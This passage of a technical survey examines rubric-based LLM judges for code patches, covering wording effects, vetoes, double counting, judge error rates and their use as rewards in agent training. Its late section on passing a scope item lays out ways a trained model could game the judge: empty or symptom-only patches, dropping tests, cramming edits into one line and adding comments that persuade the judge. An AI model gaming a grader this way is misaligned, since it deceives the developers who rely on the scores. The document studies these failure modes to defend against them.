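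Conditions and exceptions also made judges less consistent. On the constructed dialogues, agreement between models from different companies (Cohen's kappa) was 0.89 for positive English items, 0.78 for negative ones and 0.73 for those with a condition or an exception. This is a problem for scope items such as "no file other than `helpers.py` changes, unless a caller needs an update", which combines a negative rule with an exception. The version suggested earlier, which lists the three things an edit may do, avoids both, but whether it would improve agreement on patches is untested. Han and Kim measured only consistency, since they had no human labels to show which verdicts were right.

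Weaker judges may ignore the direction of an item. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for health advice and had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, grade the same answers again. Its verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. A language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been flawed, but that alone is unlikely to explain such low rates.

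The scoring convention can add to the confusion. In one convention, meeting an item is always good. The prompt in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) uses this convention and requires the rubric writer to phrase warnings as "The response does not ...". In the other convention, some items describe a fault and carry negative points, so a good response should not meet them. The judge's prompt in *RubricHub* (2026) uses this one and needs several worked examples to explain it.

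A reversed verdict on a scope item does more harm than a random error because it rewards the excess the item was meant to discourage. Under the repaired rubric for the monthly report, a reversal gives the narrow patch 9/11 and the rewrite 11/11. Agentic Rubrics uses only positive weights and starts each item with a verb such as "Avoids" or "Preserves", so at least a "yes" always means the same thing. To catch reversals, a developer can grade patches A and B with every new scope item and check that A passes and B fails.

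### Counting the same fault twice

A single unneeded change may lose points on several scope items. In the Matplotlib rubric, one item limits the fix to one method and rules out changes to unrelated methods or classes, and another forbids changes to two other classes. A patch that edits either of those classes fails both items. The two items that require `self.figure` to be set also overlap, even though the prompt told the rubric writer not to double-count. A sweeping rewrite could lose points on four separate items in the Qwen Team's rubric, which cover minimal changes, new dependencies, ease of undoing the patch and respect for the project's style.

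Double counting can reverse a ranking. Suppose the repaired rubric for the monthly report has three overlapping scope items, each with a weight of 2, for a total of 15 points. The complete rewrite fails all three and scores 9/15. The partial patch, which leaves `highest` broken, passes all three and scores 12/15. The rewrite scored higher than the patch when the rubric had only one scope item.

*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) removes identical items, which would not help here because the overlapping items use different words. The paper does not have a model merge similar items, because that would add another judgment that could be biased. A developer can instead grade a batch of patches and look for items that nearly always fail together. If one edit causes both failures, the items should share a single weight. If separate edits cause them, such as a rename and a new dependency that often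 occur in the same patch, both items can stay.

### A veto instead of a weight

In a weighted sum, a patch can make up for any fault by earning points elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this with answers to 300 medical cases. When the researchers added a recommendation for an unnecessary, risky test, the weighted sum rose by only 0.3 points, because no item forbade it. They then grouped the items, awarding a group's points only if the answer met every item in the group, and gave each group a failure clause describing a fault that cancels those points. With this scoring, the same addition lowered the score by 5.8 points. With grouping alone, the drop was 1.4 points, so the failure clauses accounted for most of it.

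A veto goes further by canceling the whole score. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary score by the verdict on every veto item:

$$
S_{\text{veto}} = S \prod_{j \in V} s_j
$$

*V* is the set of veto items, and *s*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the patch meets item *j* and 0 if it doesn't. If the scope item in the original 15-point rubric becomes a veto and also keeps its weight, the narrow patch still scores 11/15 but the rewrite scores 0. This fixes the ranking even if no one notices the two unrequested items.

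But a patch with one needless rename also scores 0, the same as a patch that doesn't work. If all 16 candidates contain some small unrequested change, they tie at 0. A wrong verdict also has a much larger effect. If the judge considers the edit to `receipt` unrequested, the root-cause fix for `invoice` scores below almost any other patch, including one that meets a minor item but fixes nothing.

The more items have to pass, the more often such errors occur. If a judge wrongly fails a good patch on each of four veto items 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, it rejects 19% of good patches. Overly prescriptive items make this much worse. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* required reports to pass every item on a checklist. Across several judges, 95.8% to 100% of correct reports passed a handwritten checklist, but only 0% to 4.2% passed a model-generated one. Only 20.8% of correct reports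 passed all of the first four generated items.

Vetoes therefore work best for clear rules that a program or a careful reader can check, such as "no existing test is deleted or disabled". In *SWE Atlas*'s refactoring tasks, a solution must pass the tests and meet every essential item, including those that forbid regressions and breaking interface changes. Experts had audited those rubrics, which makes strict scoring safer. A broad item such as "every changed line serves the request" requires too much judgment for a veto.

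For most requests, it makes more sense to apply the veto to missing work and keep a weight on unrequested changes. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a rule of this kind, in which a response that clearly fails any essential item scores zero and the other items count only if it doesn't. If the three loop corrections are essential, the partial patch for the monthly report scores 0, the complete rewrite 9/11 and the narrow patch 11/11. The scope item can then never put an incomplete patch ahead of a complete one, whatever its weight. However, partial progress also scores zero, so when no candidate fixes all three functions, the developer needs the ordinary weighted score to tell them apart.

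## How reliable rubric judgments are, and what happens in training

Weights, vetoes and careful wording help only if the judge marks the items correctly. The judge's mistakes matter more in training because the model learns from every score, including the wrong ones.

### How people corrected a judge's rubrics

In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) first tested how well people agree on whether a patch is valid. Three of the researchers, all at Google, rated 52 test-passing patches for five bugs. Agreement was low when each used their own rubric (Fleiss' kappa of 0.31), partly because they disagreed about whether unnecessary changes were acceptable. Three new raters who shared one rubric per bug agreed much better (0.66).

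The main study covered 50 bugs found by Google's sanitizers, tools that detect faults such as uninitialized values while a program runs. For each bug, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric from the bug report and the developer's fix. One person then revised the draft, and another checked the revisions.

People changed 44 of the 50 draft rubrics, mostly by deleting text. In 31 rubrics they removed superfluous requirements, including vague ones about scope, such as "changes must be minimal", and ones that would have rewarded over-editing, such as needless tests, comments or dependencies. In ten they loosened requirements that accepted only the developer's own solution. In six they refined the expected scope, for example by stating which files a fix should or should not modify.

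Gemini then judged 115 patches that passed the test for their bug. Three of the researchers had already labeled the same patches using the revised rubrics, settling disagreements by discussion. They labeled 44 valid and 71 invalid. The table compares Gemini's verdicts with those labels, using counts calculated from the published precision and recall.

| What the judge received | Agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) | Valid patches accepted (of 44) | Invalid patches accepted (of 71) |
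|---|---|---|---|
| Revised rubric | 0.57 | 41 | 22 |
| Draft rubric | 0.38 | 29 | 19 |
| Draft written without a template | 0.29 | 36 | 35 |
| Developer's fix, no rubric | 0.39 | 37 | 29 |

The revisions helped mainly by leading the judge to accept 12 more valid patches, but it also accepted three more invalid ones. On the 81 patches where the raters had agreed from the start, kappa rose from 0.52 to 0.75. The labels may somewhat favor the revised rubrics because the raters also used them.

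### Mistakes about unnecessary changes

With the revised rubrics, the judge disagreed with people on 25 patches. Shi and colleagues attribute ten of these errors to overlooked requirements, nine to unnecessary changes and six to ambiguous rubrics. Only three of the 25 errors were rejections of valid patches, so in at least six of the nine cases about unnecessary changes, the judge accepted a patch that people had rejected. People also found unnecessary changes difficult to judge, and these caused nine of the 34 initial disagreements among the raters.

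We can't calculate an error rate from the nine errors because Shi and colleagues do not report how many of the 115 patches contained unnecessary changes. Two other studies come close to measuring accuracy on scope items. In Zhu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 recognized over-editing almost perfectly, but it had the minimal repair for comparison. In Goel and colleagues' study, two model judges mostly agreed with each other, but there were no human labels to check them against. None of the three studies reports how often a judge with a rubric marks a scope item correctly. To measure that, researchers would need a set of patches in which people had labeled the unrequested changes. They could then count separately the unrequested changes the judge missed and the necessary edits it wrongly marked down.

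Shi and colleagues suggest a universal rule that any patch with unnecessary changes is invalid. This would probably make verdicts more consistent, but it would reject a patch outright for failing one broad rubric item about scope. It would also bring back a stricter form of the requirement that people had just deleted from the drafts.

### Rejected patches that had passed the tests

The researchers also applied the judge to all 1,000 patches that their repair system had written for the 50 bugs. The judge rejected 219 (43.5%) of the 504 patches that passed the tests. Of these rejections, 60.6% were for breaking a requirement in the rubric, 26.6% for missing the root cause, 7.3% for incomplete fixes and 5.5% for new problems. The broken requirement was sometimes about coding style or memory management, and some of the patches rejected for breaking a requirement did fix the bug, so 43.5% is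 not the share of broken patches.

Some of the rejections were the judge's mistakes. In five cases, it cited compilation errors even though the patches had compiled and passed the tests. The rubrics required an updated header file and its dependencies, but these patches didn't use that header.

In the labeled sample, 3 of the judge's 52 rejections and 22 of its 63 acceptances were wrong. If its other verdicts had the same error rates, about 13 of the 219 rejections and about 100 of the 285 acceptances would be wrong. The true numbers could differ considerably because the sample included at most three patches per bug. But a developer who trains on this judge's verdicts should worry more about wrong acceptances than wrong rejections.

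### How one line in the prompt changes a verdict

A judge's verdict can also depend on wording unrelated to the code. One of the notes Zhao and colleagues added to the prompt called the first candidate a refined revision and the second the original draft. The table shows how this note changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy on bug repairs.

| Difficulty | Correct repair first: no note | With note | Wrong repair first: no note | With note |
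|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.4% | 97.6% | 96.2% | 94.0% |
| Medium | 86.0% | 92.0% | 86.7% | 74.0% |
| Hard | 43.0% | 61.6% | 54.5% | 36.7% |
| All | 74.4% | 84.0% | 79.8% | 67.5% |

The note barely mattered when the right answer was obvious, but it moved accuracy on hard pairs by about 18 points in either direction. Scope items often require similarly close calls, so judgments on them may be just as easy to sway. The direction of the effect is also hard to predict, since a note saying that 90% of developers preferred the first candidate's style made the judge less likely to choose it. These results come from a small model that often failed to return a usable verdict, and a stronger judge may react less.

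Repeating the same prompt tests only a judge's consistency. When Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 review 20 patches a second time at high effort, none of its verdicts changed, yet at that setting it accepted nearly half of the wrong patches.

### How a judge's errors change with the agent

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested whether a developer can measure a judge's error rate once and assume that it stays the same. The study used patches from 35 coding agents that had the same simple software but different models or settings. Three judges read each agent's patches for 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified and predicted whether each patch resolved its issue. They saw the issue and the patch but not the test results.

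| Judge | Failing patches accepted: median agent | Range across agents | Passing patches rejected: median agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

All three judges accepted failing patches more often when the agent that wrote them was stronger. Among failures on the same issues, the rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the judge's false acceptance rate ranged from 0.76 to 0.87. False acceptance was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of another agent, OpenHands. Some of the failing patches may be correct solutions that the tests reject. The study also measured correctness rather than scope.

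The agents in this study were separate public systems, not successive versions of one model in training. But training also changes the patches that a judge sees, so its error rate could change in a similar way. For a scope item, the share of patches that the judge passes is

$$
q = p\,t + (1-p)\,f
$$

where *p* is the share of patches that really meet the item, *t* is the share of those that the judge passes, and *f* is the share of the others that it passes by mistake. Suppose *p* is 50%, *t* is 90% and *f* is 40%. The judge then passes 65% of patches. If training lowers *p* to 40% but raises *f* to 60%, the judge passes 72%. The score has improved although more patches now contain unrequested changes.

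### A small weight on the fix in Orchard

Researchers have trained coding agents with rubric scores, but the published results include little about patch size. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge the issue, a record of every step the agent took and the final patch. The judge scored seven aspects of the work from 0 to 1. One aspect concerns the fix itself and has a weight of 0.15. The other six, with a combined weight of 0.85, concern how the agent checked its work, such as whether it wrote a test that reproduced the problem.

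Any deduction for unrequested code changes would come out of the score for the fix, so even the worst over-editing could lower that score by at most 0.15 points. When the developer's fix and tests were available, the judge received them as a reference, but only to help it grade the agent's own tests. Its instructions told it not to grade how closely the patch matched the developer's edit. This avoids penalizing valid alternative fixes, but it also means the judge does not judge the patch's size against the developer's.

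During training, the agent went from resolving about 60% of SWE-bench Verified issues to a peak of 70.3%, and the judge's average score rose to 0.76. Neither figure measures patch size. The total score could even rise while the fixes got worse. If the score for the fix fell from 0.8 to 0.2 and the average for the other six aspects rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the total would rise from 0.63 to 0.71.

A reward for checking could also make patches larger. An agent that writes more tests and reproduction scripts may leave more of them in its final patch, as some systems in the survey by Luo and colleagues did. Only the useful tests belong there.

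The rubric's contribution to the success rate is also uncertain. After training with the rubric, the agent resolved 69.7% of issues. Peng and colleagues combined test results with guidance from a larger model instead, and got 69.3% from the same base model, a difference of two issues out of 500.

### Edit constraints in SWE-TRACE

*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026), from the phone maker vivo, gives scope items a clearer role. For each issue, a model writes a rubric with four kinds of criteria: which files or functions should be relevant, what kind of edit to make, whether the agent works in an orderly way, and how many steps it should need. An edit criterion might name the function to change or a property that the change must preserve. A trained reward model then scores how well the agent's work meets the weighted criteria.

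The abstract describes this as feedback on intermediate steps, but in reinforcement learning the reward model scores only the completed run. If *s* is that score, from 0 to 1, the reward is

$$
R = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests fail} \\ \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests pass} \end{cases}
$$

The constant γ lies between 1/2 and 1, so every run that passes the tests gets a higher reward than every run that fails them. If γ is 0.8, passing runs score between 0.8 and 1, and failing runs score between 0 and 0.2. If patch A had a rubric score of 1 and patch B had 0.7, their rewards would be 1 and 0.94. A narrow patch that left the bug in place could get at most 0.2.

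The reward model scores individual steps only after training, when the agent is solving new issues. The agent proposes several next actions, the reward model scores each one as a continuation of the work so far, and the agent carries out the most promising one. This raised the larger model's success rate from 63.5% to 71.2%. Running several complete attempts in parallel reached 69.9% and took almost twice as long.

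To measure the effect of the rubric on training, Han and colleagues also trained the same models with test results as the only reward:

| Model | Reward | Issues resolved | Tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Tests only | 36.2% | 29,800 |
| Qwen3-4B | Tests and rubric | 38.9% | 26,800 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Tests only | 61.1% | 30,600 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Tests and rubric | 63.5% | 27,600 |

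The rubric helped both models resolve slightly more issues with about 10% fewer tokens. But those tokens include the agent's searching and reasoning, so an agent could use fewer by exploring less and still rewrite a whole function. Han and colleagues did not measure patch size or train a version without the edit constraints, so the experiment can't show whether those constraints led to narrower patches.

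### Why a small rubric weight can still have a large effect

The reward formula seems to limit the rubric's influence, because a passing run can gain at most 1 − γ from it. But the training algorithm, GRPO, compares several runs on the same issue. It subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If every run in the group passes, γ cancels out:

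$$
A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R} = \frac{(1-\gamma)(s_i - \bar{s})}{(1-\gamma)\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}
$$

The advantage *A*<sub>i</sub> determines how strongly training encourages or discourages run *i*. The formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose four runs pass, and three score 0.95 on the rubric while the fourth scores 0.90. The fourth run's advantage is −1.73, and it would still be −1.73 if the run had scored 0.20.

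A scope item with a small weight can therefore strongly influence training once the model usually passes the tests. This helps if the judge is right about the unrequested change. But if the judge wrongly deducts a little for the necessary edit to `receipt`, training may discourage that edit as strongly as it would a complete rewrite. Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation would limit the effect of small deductions.

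The same cancellation happens when every run fails the tests, so the rubric alone determines which failed attempt training encourages. Han and colleagues included failing runs on purpose, because an attempt that finds the right function has made progress even if the fix doesn't work. But a run that edits almost nothing could also score well on the edit constraints, so training might teach the model to submit tiny patches for issues it can't yet solve.

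### Passing a scope item without improving the patch

A model can learn to exploit an evaluator's weaknesses during training even when the evaluator is a person. Li cites Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human feedback can make people more likely to accept a model's wrong answers. The following ways of exploiting a scope item are possibilities inferred from how such items work, rather than observed in training.

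The simplest way to game the scope items is to do too little. An empty patch contains no unrequested changes, so it passes them all. The best protection is to score scope only for patches that pass the tests. Failing runs could still earn credit for other signs of progress, such as finding the right function. The tests have to cover the whole request, or a patch for the monthly report that corrects only `total` will still pass.

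A symptom fix, such as copying the workaround into `invoice`, can also pass the gate. Such fixes are common even without a reward for small patches. In the Google study, the judge rejected about 58 of the 504 test-passing patches for missing the root cause, and some of these suppressed the sanitizer's warning instead of removing the fault. To catch the symptom fix, the gate needs a test that calls `total` directly and another for `invoice([])`. The rubric should also include an essential item such as "`total([1, 2, 3])` returns 6", so that a smaller diff can't make up for leaving the cause in place.

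A model might also learn to leave out tests, because each one adds lines that a judge could consider unrequested. If the project expects a test with every fix, the rubric should require one and the scope item should explicitly allow it. A program can check that the new test fails on the original code and passes on the corrected code, which rules out a test that checks nothing. The rubric shouldn't require tests where the project doesn't expect them, since people deleted demands for needless tests from Gemini's rubrics.

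If the judge pays attention to the number of changed lines, the model can put more into each line. The following version of `total` changes only one line of the original, as patch A does:

```python
def total(x):
    s = 0
    for i in range(len(x := list(x or []))):
        s += x[i]
    return s
```

This patch fixes the bug, but it also makes `total(None)` return 0 instead of raising an error, which nobody requested. Both patches count as two changed lines, but this one needs nine token edits where patch A needs two, so counting tokens would expose the difference. Running both patches on inputs such as `None` would also reveal the new behavior. When a model joins separate statements with semicolons, a code formatter can put each on its own line before the judge sees the diff.

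Finally, a model might learn to justify its extra edits instead of removing them. It could add a comment saying that the `None` check is "required for correctness", and the judge might then count the check as part of the fix. The notes that Zhao and colleagues added show that a description can sway a judge, but those notes were part of the judge's instructions, which it had some reason to rely on. In Li's randomized experiment with 21 agents and 100 issues, showing the judge an agent's final message did not detectably make it accept more failing patches. However, nobody had trained those agents to persuade the judge, so a model rewarded for convincing explanations might sway it more often.

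Hiding the final message removes one way to persuade the judge, but comments remain visible in the diff. A stricter method requires the judge to name the evidence for each edit, such as a phrase in the request, a test, or a caller that would otherwise break. A program can then undo the edit and check whether the test or caller fails. Undoing the edit to `receipt` would break that function, so the justification holds, but undoing the `None` check breaks nothing that the request or the existing code needs.

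### Checking the judge during training

Many teams check a judge by periodically having it score the same labeled examples. Li points out that this can detect changes in the judge but not new mistakes it makes because the patches have changed. A judge could stay perfectly accurate on 100 old patches while the model in training learned to make a kind of unnecessary change that none of them contains.

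Using judges' error rates on one version of an agent to correct their scores for the next can make comparisons between the two versions less accurate. When Li did this, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges' scores also did little to reduce the need for new labels. With 80 labeled issues, adding the scores narrowed the uncertainty interval for the difference between two versions by only 5%.

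A developer therefore needs to label new patches throughout training. At each checkpoint, people could check a random sample of patches for unrequested and missing changes without seeing the judge's scores. The developer could also track the edit distance of passing patches on a fixed set of requests, including some that need edits in several places. If the judge's score rises while edit distance stays the same, the model may be learning to satisfy the judge rather than to edit narrowly. If edit distance falls but more of the multi-edit requests fail, the model is leaving necessary code out of its patches.
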